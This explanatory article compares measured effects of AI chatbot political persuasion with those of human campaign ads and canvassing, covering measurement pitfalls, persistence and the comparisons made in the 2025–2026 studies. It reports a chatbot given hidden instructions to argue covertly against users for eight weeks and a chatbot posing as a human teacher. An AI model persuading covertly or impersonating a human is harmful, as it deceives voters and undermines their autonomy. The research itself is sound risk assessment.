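# Measuring AI persuasion in elections against human persuasion

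## What a persuasion effect is and how it is measured

Political persuasion by AI means using an AI system to change what people think or do about candidates and policies. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write and hold conversations. Some research also covers LLM agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, for example by running social media accounts or sending messages. Political scientists, psychologists and AI developers have run randomised experiments on AI persuasion with more than 100,000 participants in total. The natural comparison for the results is what human campaigners achieve with advertisements, phone calls and doorstep visits.

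The results often reach the public as a single number. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, an account from Cornell University, reported that chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences "by 10 percentage points or more in many cases". A percentage point (pp) is the unit for a difference between two percentages, so support that rises from 40% to 43% has risen 3 pp. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 pp. The two figures measure different things under different conditions, so they do not show that a chatbot is worth ten advertising campaigns. What, then, does a ten-point effect in a study show about an election?

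### The basic comparison

A persuasion effect is the average difference in an outcome between people randomly assigned to a persuasive message and people assigned to a control condition:

effect = average outcome in the message group − average outcome in the control group

Persuasion experiments use a control group because people's answers drift for reasons unrelated to the message. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports chatbot experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and one of its side results shows this drift. Canadian supporters of Mark Carney who began at a 100% chance of voting reported a chance about 1.2 points lower after a chatbot had argued for Carney. This probably happened because answers at the top of a scale can only move down, so random variation looks like a decline, and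 not because the chatbot discouraged them from voting. A control group's answers vary in the same way, so subtracting its change from the chatbot group's change removes the drift from the estimated effect.

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which recruited and usually paid participants have to see the message. Field experiments also assign people at random, but they reach people in their ordinary lives, where they may ignore the message.

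A persuasion effect is measured the same way however the message works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that a person can weigh, while manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. Because a change of opinion looks the same on a survey either way, the paper measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much it sways people (efficacy).

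### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that a person has to receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to chatbots and object that almost all research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance.

The objection is fair, because a survey experiment guarantees the first step, getting people's attention. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults. Participants had to exchange at least two turns with the model to be paid, and they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average. Attention is harder to get outside a survey. When Chen and colleagues placed advertisements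 on Meta's platforms offering a dollar for a chat with a political chatbot, 8,253 people saw them, but this led to only 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate of under 1%.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared covert and open persuasion in one sample of 3,160 people, who used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation during the closing survey. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). The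 one open conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as much.

How much of that gap comes from people never receiving the message? Four in ten of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income at all. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard it argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions could affect only people who had such a conversation, then

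effect on everyone assigned = share reached × effect on those reached

and the effect on those reached is 0.034 divided by 0.51, or a little under 0.07. So missing exposure accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five lies with acceptance: the people whom the message did reach moved far less than people in the survey conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is simply a weaker treatment than a sustained argument. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, against 212 words in the open one.

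Even this field experiment gave the persuader more favorable conditions than ordinary life would. The researchers paid participants to hold ten conversations a week, and when exposure was low, they put an economics news story and suggested conversation topics on the home screen.

### Scale points are not votes

Most studies ask people to rate their opinions on a scale, often from 0 to 100, and report the average change. A one-point change on this scale does not mean that one per cent of voters changed their vote.

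An imaginary electorate of ten people is choosing between Adams and Baker. Each person's preference is scored from 0 (strongly for Adams) to 100 (strongly for Baker), and each votes for the candidate whose end of the scale is nearer. A chatbot moves each of them 5 points towards Baker.

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 35 | 48 | 60 | 72 | 85 | 92 |
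| After | 10 | 17 | 25 | 33 | 40 | 53 | 65 | 77 | 90 | 97 |

All ten voters have changed their opinion, but only voter 6, who crossed the midpoint, has changed their vote. Baker goes from four votes to five, a gain of 10 percentage points. If voter 6 had started at 40, the same 5-point shift would have gained Baker no votes. If voters 4, 5 and 6 had started at 46, 47 and 48, it would have gained Baker three votes, or 30 percentage points. The average shift is the same in each case, but the change in votes depends on how many people start just below the midpoint.

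The conversion from scale points to votes also varies in real data. Velez and colleagues recoded one of their questions as a hypothetical ballot, counting support as a yes and everything else as a no. The open conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about 12% of the scale's range, and moved the hypothetical vote by 21 pp. The covert chatbot's effect of 0.05 scale points corresponded to 1 pp, an estimate too noisy to distinguish from zero.

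The way researchers report effects adds to the confusion. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with political statements on what they call a percentage point scale, and they give their effects in "pp". Waldron quotes David Rand, a co-author, as claiming that their most persuasive model shifted "opposition voters" by 25 percentage points. These participants were rating a policy statement they had disagreed with, not choosing between candidates, and their average agreement rose by 25 points out of 100.

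Asking people directly how they would vote is safer than inferring it from a 0–100 scale, and Lin and colleagues used both measures. In Canada, the two sides' chatbots left people about 10 points apart on the scale and 8 to 10 pp apart in the share who said they would vote for a given candidate. In the United States, the gaps were 2.9 points and 2 to 3 pp. The two measures gave similar numbers in these elections, but they may not in others. Voting intentions are also still survey answers, which may differ from how people actually vote.

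### Compared with what, when, and among whom

Three decisions about design can double or halve the number that a study reports, with no change in the chatbot.

Studies differ in their comparison condition. Many compare the chatbot with no political message. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the control group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instead had the control group talk to an AI about something neutral, so that the measured effect excludes any effect of merely chatting with a machine.

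The Canadian and Polish experiments by Lin and colleagues compared people who talked to a chatbot for one candidate with people who talked to a chatbot for the other, with no neutral group. The gaps between the two groups were 10.05 points in Canada and 9.94 in Poland, but each group had moved only about 5 points from where it started. The larger figure measures how differently voters end up after hearing one side's chatbot instead of the other's. About 5 points is a better starting estimate of what a campaign would gain by adding a chatbot to an otherwise unchanged race, although without a control group, this before-and-after change may include shifts in opinion that the chatbot didn't cause.

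The choice of comparison group can reverse a conclusion. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, Lin and colleagues found a difference of about 15 points between strong opponents who talked to a pro-legalisation chatbot and those who talked to a neutral one. Among people with less extreme views, they found a difference of about 23 points between those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure and those who talked to one arguing against it. The larger figure doesn't show that the moderates were easier to persuade, because it combines the effects of two chatbots arguing in opposite directions. If each chatbot produced half the difference, the moderates moved by 11 or 12 points, less than the strong opponents.

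Comparing a conversation with another persuasive message is a tougher test. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model. Those figures imply that the conversation's effect is roughly 10 points if the voter would otherwise have seen no persuasion, but only about 3 if they would have read the text.

Timing matters as much, because most studies take their main measurement within minutes and effects can fade. Persistence is the share of the effect that remains at a later measurement. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for immigrants' access to college benefits moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale immediately and by 0.206 points five weeks later, a persistence of 57%. Persistence also depends on whether one counts scale points or people. On one of the questions behind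 that scale, the increase in the share of supporters fell from about 13 pp to about 5 pp, a persistence of under 40%. In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure for the American election experiment at roughly one-third.

Delayed figures have their own weakness, because some participants don't return for the second survey. In the immigration study, 3,412 of 5,198 returned. Lin and colleagues checked their American results by assuming that the effect had vanished in the 16% who did not return, which is a sensible worst case. The delayed figure is still the relevant one for a conversation held weeks before polling day.

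The size of a persuasion effect also depends on whose opinions are averaged. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive set-up in the British experiments shifted opinion by 16 points among all participants and by 26 among those who had disagreed at the start. People who already agree have little room to move, and an electorate contains many of them, so the figure for opponents overstates the average change in opinion. The gap does not always appear, since Chen and colleagues found similar effects when they looked only at opponents.

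Who is most affected also seems to depend on whether the outcome is an attitude or an action. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not yet support the cause, while effects on behaviour, such as signing a petition, were concentrated among people who already did. Getting existing supporters to act is mobilisation, and a study that reports results only for opponents will largely miss it.

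### Why ratings of persuasiveness do not measure persuasion

A cheaper method skips the control group and asks people how convincing a message seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's 2024 risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on raters' impressions instead of measured changes of opinion. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* similarly notes that the messages people like are often the ones that persuade them, but that making a message more likeable does not necessarily make it more persuasive.

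*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of .41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitudes, and took this as support for using such judgements to plan campaigns. But a correlation across people does not show which message works better. Some people are receptive to arguments in general, so they rate whatever they read highly and also shift further, which is enough to produce a positive correlation.

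Suppose message A gets an average rating of 70 and moves opinion by 3 points, while message B gets 60 and moves opinion by 5. Within each audience, people who gave higher ratings may well have moved further, and the correlation between ratings and opinion change across everyone can be strongly positive. A developer who compared the two average ratings would still wrongly pick A as the more dangerous message.

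## How much human campaigns change votes

Political scientists have tested human campaigning against control groups for decades. Their estimates range from roughly zero, for candidates in general elections, to several percentage points, for ballot measures and other choices where voters have no party label to follow. A chatbot can therefore look far stronger than a human campaign or about as weak, depending on the estimate used for comparison.

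### Contact from real campaigns

The lowest estimates come from field experiments. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 49 American studies, most of them randomised, including nine of the authors' own. The studies cover real campaigns, which chose their own targets and messages and used mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets, television and online advertisements. Kalla and Broockman converted each result into percentage points of vote share. Where they could, they estimated the effect on the people the campaign actually reached, rather than on everyone it tried to reach.

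In the existing studies, campaign contact during the last two months before a general election moved vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter persuaded in 800. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55 points. Some of the experiments randomised whole precincts and used official vote counts. Their average effect was −0.02 points, so faulty survey answers do not explain the result.

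This evidence was weakest on personal contact, which few researchers had studied. Their estimates averaged −2 pp, with a margin of error of more than 3 points either way. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran their nine new studies with Working America, a national canvassing organisation, in 2015 and 2016. The organisation recruited voters by mail to an online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them with either a persuasive script or a placebo conversation on another subject, and both groups answered later surveys. The placebo visits identified people in the control group who would come to the door, so the researchers could compare them with similar people who talked to a persuader. In the persuasive script, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then described the candidates' records on it.

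With the new studies included, the average effect of contact close to a general election was 0.58 pp (interval −0.50 to 1.66) for personal contact and 0.28 pp (−0.27 to 0.83) for mail, advertisements and other impersonal contact. These canvassers had spoken to the voters face to face, so the problem, in Zaller's terms, was mostly acceptance of the message rather than reception. The canvassers were also good at their job. Working America's visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 pp in a Philadelphia mayoral primary and raised turnout by nearly 2 pp in North Carolina.

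Kalla and Broockman's best guess of the effect in general elections is zero, but their data do not rule out effects of about half a percentage point per contact. Most of the studies tested a single contact, and the paper acknowledges that many contacts, each with an effect too small to detect, might together decide a close race. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole programme, an $8.9 million social media advertising campaign against Donald Trump that ran for eight months in five battleground states. It found no average change in turnout, but this does not show whether the advertisements changed anyone's choice of candidate.

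### Where contact does move votes

Campaigns change more votes when voters can't choose by party. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.23 pp (1.44 to 5.03) across ballot measures and 4.51 pp (−1.40 to 10.42) in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party. The paper describes both effects as clearly significant, which is too strong for primaries because the interval includes zero, although the Philadelphia experiment also suggests an effect there.

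Early contact also works, for a while. When campaigns reached voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the result at once, the average effect was 2.13 pp, with an interval that just included zero. In the studies that measured the effects of early contact later, the average was −0.59 pp. Four campaigns show the pattern, with effects in percentage points:

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
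|---|---|---|---|
| Mail in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television for Rick Perry, governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the numbers in the first column differ reliably from zero. The Perry advertisements lost their effect within a week. These four cases probably overstate the effect of early contact, because they lie well above the 2.13 pp average. Also, the canvassers who had an effect on the Ohio Senate race in August had almost none on the presidential race in the same conversations. Still, because effects fade, an experiment conducted in a month with little campaigning is a poor basis for predicting an election result.

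Three late campaigns did seem to change votes, all against unusual opponents. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it, then wrote to them about the Republican senator's record on abortion, which many had misunderstood. The letters moved their votes by 3.9 pp. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left leaflets about the governor's support for an unpopular law on bathroom use by transgender people. An early experiment suggested that the leaflets won over Black voters and put off white ones, so the organisation removed many white voters from its list. In Ohio, an estimated 2.75 pp gain in the presidential race followed similar retargeting. Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes. Even if they are real, each campaign had to pay for surveys or experiments to find the few voters who would respond.

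### Advertisements that people have to watch

Most tests of chatbots are survey experiments, so survey experiments on advertisements are a closer comparison. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) repeated one design in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, with 34,000 participants in total from the polling company YouGov. Each participant watched either one or two campaign advertisements or, as a control, a car insurance advertisement, and then answered a short survey. The 59 experiments covered 49 campaign advertisements, which the researchers chose each week for their prominence in the campaign at that time.

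An advertisement moved people's rating of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1% of the scale's range. This effect is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so it is not distinguishable from zero, though some shift in votes is likely.

Coppock and colleagues found little evidence that the small average effect hides advertisements that work very well on some people and backfire on others. Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones, and effects were similar in battleground states and the rest of the country, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The estimated spread of true effects between experiments was about 2 percentage points for vote choice, so a few advertisements could shift vote choice by several points,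 but none by ten. An undated list of *Errata* corrects eight errors in the article, including a p-value of 0.096 misprinted as 0.96, but none of the corrections changes a conclusion.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) has since made the estimate more precise by using much more data. It analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and about half a million respondents. They include every experiment of this type that Swayable ran in the 2018 and 2020 elections, so nobody could leave out disappointing results. Several authors work or have worked for Swayable, but their agreement with the company let them publish whatever they found.

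Participants saw a campaign advertisement or, in the control group, a public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for each candidate from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues rescaled the answers to 0–100, so their "percentage points" are points on that scale, although the results were similar when they recoded the answers as votes. The average advertisement moved this measure by 2.27 points in 2018, 1.18 in 2020 contests below the presidency, and 0.85 in the 2020 presidential race. Effects on favourability were slightly larger, at 2.6, 1.4 and 1.0 points. The 2018 figure is the least reliable, because people in the control group chose "no opinion" more often and the main analysis excludes those answers.

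For presidential advertisements, Coppock and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.7 percentage points, close to Hewitt and colleagues' estimate of 0.85, which has a narrow interval of 0.69 to 1.00. One viewing, with the viewer's attention guaranteed, has an effect of a little under one percentage point.

Advertisements varied in how well they persuaded, typically differing from the average effect by about half its size. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code the advertisements for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features that consultants and academics consider important, but hardly any feature predicted success from one set of elections to the next. A campaign can still find its best advertisement by testing several, and simulations in the paper suggest spending 10–13% of a media budget on this. Comparing AI with an average advertisement is therefore an easier test for AI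 than comparing it with the one a well-funded campaign would pick after testing.

### Long conversations at the door

Deep canvassing is the human technique most like a chatbot session. A canvasser holds a long conversation with a voter at the door, listens without judging and swaps personal stories. An advertisement is less similar because it lasts perhaps half a minute and cannot respond to the viewer.

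In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested whether canvassers in South Florida could change voters' attitudes toward transgender people by talking with them for about ten minutes. A control group talked about recycling. Among the 501 people who came to the door, the persuasive conversations improved attitudes by 0.16 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least three months. A difference in support for a law against discrimination appeared only at six weeks, when the survey began to define the word "transgender", which suggests that many people in the control group had not understood the earlier question.

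*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three later, larger experiments with 6,869 voters in seven places. The first, before the 2018 midterm elections, concerned unauthorised immigrants. Canvassers asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion, told stories about immigrants they knew, and then made their arguments. These conversations moved a combined measure of prejudice and policy views by 0.08 standard deviations. The effect on policy views alone was 0.11 standard deviations after a week and 0.08 after about four and a half months, so roughly 70% of it persisted.

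The share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Much of the change may therefore have come from people who already leaned towards a policy and came to support it more strongly.

A second group of voters heard the same arguments and corrections of common misconceptions, but without the exchange of stories. The effect on them was 0.02 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero and reliably smaller than the effect of the full conversation. The full conversation also lasted longer (11 minutes rather than 5), which could explain part of the difference. Kalla and Broockman doubt this, because in their second experiment a conversation of under 8 minutes worked about as well as one of over 10. A chatbot that argues its case for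 nine minutes lasts about as long as the full conversation, but its content is closer to that of the version without stories.

The second experiment, in four cities, returned to attitudes towards transgender people. Conversations again moved opinion by 0.08 standard deviations, whether voters told their own stories or only watched and discussed a video of a transgender woman telling hers. The third experiment used phone conversations, which moved opinion by 0.04 standard deviations. Both effects were still present a month later. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), a later study by the same pair, also supports the value of hearing about another person's experience, as distinct from recalling one's own.

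These effects were about half the size of the Florida result or less. Kalla and Broockman had predicted a drop because the new partner organisations had less practice with long conversations. The larger trials are the better guide to what a campaign could expect.

In the study by Velez and colleagues, the one open conversation with a chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, over four times the 0.08 from deep canvassing. But that conversation was about a different issue, and the survey took place on the same occasion. The canvassing figures come from surveys days or months later that participants had no reason to connect with the visit. They also include people who opened the door and then declined to talk. Among those who took part in the conversation, the effects were 0.08 to 0.12.

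### Why the yardsticks disagree

For presidential advertisements, the survey and field results differ less than they seem to. The survey estimates, 0.7 and 0.85 percentage points, are close to the upper limit of 0.83 points from field experiments on impersonal contact. The larger difference is between types of contest. Every estimate is low for candidates in general elections, while effects of several points are common for issues and little-known contests.

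Forced attention accounts for some of the remaining difference. According to the *Errata*, 91–96% of people shown a campaign advertisement in the 2016 advertising tests remembered seeing one, whereas a television audience can leave the room. But attention cannot explain why canvassers who talked to voters in person barely persuaded them.

The North Carolina canvassers left literature about the race for governor and a state Supreme Court race with no party labels. Support shifted by 0.18 standard deviations in the court race and by 0.07 in the race for governor, though the smaller shift was statistically uncertain. Some people may have had the leaflets in front of them when they answered the survey, but that would apply to both races.

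Two explanations fit this result. Voters may stay loyal to their party whatever they hear, or they may already know so much about the main candidates that another message adds little. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tried to determine which is right by testing 291 messages on 113,742 participants during the 2020 presidential election. Their results favour the second explanation, because information persuaded participants more when it was about a candidate they knew less about. If that is right, a persuader could have larger effects than campaigns usually do by giving voters relevant facts they don't already know, but not by repeating the news.

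The evidence on timing is mixed. In the field experiments, early effects faded and late contact did not work. Hewitt and colleagues found that effects on favourability shrank as election day approached, but did not find this for vote choice. Coppock and colleagues tested each of seven advertisements in more than one week and found no significant change in their effects.

Early effects may fade because voters hear the other side's case as a campaign intensifies. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that experiments overstate campaign effects partly because they isolate one message from competing ones. Deep canvassing is a partial exception. The immigration conversations kept their effect through an election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned of a migrant caravan, and the effects on attitudes towards transgender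 people survived an opposing advertisement that the researchers placed in the follow-up survey.

The table sets out the human yardsticks, with "SD" for standard deviations.

| Yardstick | Setting | Outcome | Average effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late campaign contact (Kalla and Broockman) | Field, last two months of general elections | Vote choice | 0.13 pp in existing studies; 0.58 pp for personal contact with new studies added | No clear effect to persist |
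| Early campaign contact (same study) | Field, over two months before general elections | Vote choice | 2.13 pp, interval includes zero | None detectable later |
| Ballot measures (same study) | Field, close to the vote | Vote choice | 3.23 pp | Not tracked |
| Primaries (same study) | Field, close to the vote | Vote choice | 4.51 pp, interval includes zero | In Philadelphia, about 9 of 11 pp in the final week, but uncertain |
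| One presidential advertisement, 2016 (Coppock and colleagues) | Survey | Favourability, 1–5; vote choice | 0.049 scale points; 0.7 pp, not significant | Not measured |
| One advertisement, 2018 and 2020 (Hewitt and colleagues) | Survey | Likelihood of voting for a candidate, 0–100 | 2.27 points in 2018; 1.18 below the presidency and 0.85 for president in 2020 | Not measured |
| Deep canvassing, Florida (*Durably reducing transphobia*) | Field, at the door | Attitudes to transgender people | 0.16 SD | At least 3 months |
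| Deep canvassing, later trials (Kalla and Broockman) | Field, at the door | Attitudes to immigrants or transgender people | 0.08 SD | About 4.5 months for immigration; at least 1 month for transgender people |
| Deep canvassing by phone (same study) | Field, phone | Attitudes to transgender people | 0.04 SD | At least 1 month |

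## Chatbots tested against campaign advertisements

Two studies from Yale University each randomly assigned people within a single survey to a chatbot, a piece of human campaign material or an unrelated video. This design avoids a problem with comparing effects from separate surveys, where a gap between chatbots and advertisements may be due to differences in the people, the question or the timing. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that newer chatbots were clearly more persuasive than an advertisement.

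A comparison like this shows which of two messages moves a given group of people more once everyone has received it, but not which would win more votes. Outside a survey, an advertisement can play before a YouTube video that someone wants to watch, while a chatbot needs that person to write back. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for advertisements, but this estimate depends heavily on assumptions about getting people to watch or reply.

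Both studies also measured support for policies rather than candidates. A single video in these surveys raised support for its side by between 10 and 19 percentage points, while Coppock and colleagues estimated that a presidential advertisement changed vote choice by 0.7 points. So a chatbot that matches an advertisement about college tuition has matched a message that already works well. A chatbot might also match a presidential advertisement but change very few votes.

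### The 2025 experiments

The first experiment, in December 2024, was about whether unauthorised immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a person arguing that they should. Others had a text conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. It had instructions to keep each message under 60 words, listen and show compassion, and answer a list of common objections. In half of the conversations it introduced itself as an AI, and in the other half as Nicole, a 34-year-old teacher from El Paso, Texas.

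The video moved people 0.349 points on the five-point scale immediately and 0.196 points five weeks later, almost the same as the chatbot's 0.363 and 0.206. Both kept a little over half of their initial effect, so the effect of taking part in a conversation lasted no better than the effect of watching a video. People who talked to the chatbot under its false identity, "Nicole", moved as far, on average, as people who talked to a declared AI.

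The difference between the chatbot's effect and the video's has a p-value of 0.60, which implies a margin of error of about 0.05 scale points. The chatbot's true lead could therefore be as large as 0.07 points, a fifth of the video's effect, or the video could be slightly more persuasive. The experiment rules out a large advantage for this chatbot over this video, but not a small one.

The second experiment, in March 2025, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and shorter videos on three issues. The table gives the effects in points on a five-point scale, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

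| Position argued | Length of video | Chatbot | Video | Chatbot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a $15 federal minimum wage | 30 seconds | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.030 (0.046) |
| For resident tuition for unauthorised immigrants | 43 seconds | 0.476 | 0.510 | −0.033 (0.049) |
| For letting transgender people use the restroom of the gender they live as | 60 seconds | 0.212 | 0.351 | −0.131 (0.037) |

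The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive on the first two issues, but the video was clearly more persuasive on the third, the transgender issue. Across all three issues, the videos were more persuasive by 0.059 points, a small but statistically significant difference that came mostly from the third issue. On a yes-or-no measure, which counts only whether people support the policy, the overall difference was 0.1 percentage points. "About as persuasive" summarizes these results fairly, though it slightly favors the chatbot.

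The chatbot also took much more of people's time. A conversation could last up to 500 seconds, and the chatbot typically wrote 260 to 290 words in it. A 43-second video contains about 110 words at an ordinary speaking pace. The videos were at least as persuasive and required much less attention, which makes little difference in a survey that pays people to stay but would matter a good deal to a campaign.

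### The lead in 2026

Chen, Kalla and Le ran the first of their two experiments in August 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked the same question about college tuition and showed the same 43-second video. This time the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the five-point scale, the effects were 0.569 for the chatbots and 0.415 for the advertisement.

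All four models beat the advertisement, and even for the weakest, Grok 4 at 18.8 points, the gap is about three times its standard error. Between 1.4% and 2.0% of the people assigned to a chatbot gave no final answer, compared with 0.4% of those assigned to the advertisement, which is far too little dropout to produce a gap of 6.8 points.

The paper concludes more broadly that modern LLMs outperform standard campaign advertisements, based on a study with 19,145 participants, seven models and two issues. Most of that evidence does not involve an advertisement. The second experiment, in November 2025, introduced Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but it had no human arm, so these three models were never compared with an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the video failed to display in August, and the researchers had to use a figure from the earlier study. They did not test the transgender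 issue, on which the video had clearly won in 2025. The direct evidence is thus a single comparison in which 954 people were assigned to the advertisement.

Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, so it allows an indirect comparison between the advertisement and the newer models. In November, among people who opposed resident tuition for unauthorised immigrants, Grok 4 increased support by 19.1 percentage points, GPT-5 by 22.5, Gemini 3 by 25.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 31.4. Since Grok 4 had beaten the advertisement in August, it would be surprising if Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the advertisement. But the November participants were all opponents, and nobody knows how the advertisement would have done with them.

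The comparison also included only one advertisement, and a better one might have had a larger effect. Hewitt and colleagues found that the effects of campaign advertisements typically differ from the average effect by about half of that average. Suppose that advertisements about immigration vary as much and that this one was average. An advertisement one standard deviation better would then have an effect of about 20 points, the same as the chatbots. Roughly one in six would be at least that good, so a campaign that tested five would have a better than even chance of finding one. This calculation is rough because Hewitt and colleagues studied advertisements about candidates, but it suggests that the chatbots' lead is no larger than the difference between an ordinary advertisement and a good one.

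### The borrowed figure for the minimum wage

In March 2025, the minimum-wage video raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 9.7 percentage points. The August participants were further to the left and included more women than the March participants, and people on the left might be harder to turn against a higher minimum wage. Chen, Kalla and Le therefore recalculated the March result, giving more weight to participants who resembled the August ones, and the estimate fell to 5.9 points. The chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points, so the video appears less than half as persuasive as the chatbots with the adjusted estimate, compared with about 70% as persuasive with the original one.

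The adjustment is reasonable in principle, but it makes a randomised comparison depend on a statistical model. Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers measured, not for anything else that changed between March and August. The new figure's standard error is also oddly small. It is 0.8 points, half the original 1.6, although the participants are the same and reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise. The two figures may come from different estimation methods, but 0.8 is probably too low.

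This figure also does not by itself show that chatbots have improved. In March, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised opposition by 12.5 points, which is not distinguishable from the newer models' 13.6. If the August participants were harder to persuade, the older chatbot would have done worse with them too. The newer models would be much better than the older one if its effect shrank in the same proportion as the advertisement's, to about 7.6 points, but hardly better if it did not shrink at all. Showing progress on this issue therefore requires a reweighted figure for the old chatbot as well as for the old advertisement.

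### Did the chatbots get better or the advertisement worse?

Resident tuition is the only issue for which three surveys included human material. The table shows by how many percentage points each persuader raised the share of people who supported it, with standard errors in brackets.

| Survey | Chatbot | Human material | Chatbot's effect | Video's effect | Words by the chatbot in a typical conversation |
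|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three-minute video | 15.5 (1.3) | 15.7 (1.5) | 233 as a teacher, 286 as an AI |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43-second video | 20.3 (1.9) | 19.1 (1.9) | 287 |
| August 2025 | Four newer models | Same 43-second video | 20.3 (0.9) | 13.5 (1.3) | 614, both issues, without GPT-4.1 |

The chatbots' effect on this measure did not change between March and August. The chatbots overtook the advertisement because its effect fell by almost six points, although the video was the same. On the five-point scale, the chatbots' effect did rise, from 0.476 to 0.569, while the advertisement's fell from 0.510 to 0.415.

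The video was unchanged, so its smaller effect in August must be due to a different audience or to chance. The August participants supported resident tuition somewhat more to begin with, which left fewer people to win over. If that made persuasion harder for the video and the chatbots alike, the drop in the video's effect shows how much harder, and chatbots that did as well as before must have improved. This is the best argument that newer models overtook advertisements, and it is a decent one, but it assumes that the new audience was equally resistant to a video and to a conversation. A chatbot can respond to a person's remaining objections, so its effect might fall less than a video's when the most easily persuaded people are gone, even if the model has not improved.

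Chance is also hard to rule out. The chatbots' lead on the yes-or-no measure grew by about 5.4 points between the two surveys, roughly twice the standard error of that change. The evidence for growth is stronger on the five-point scale, where the increase was about three times its standard error. The lead probably grew, but the amount is uncertain.

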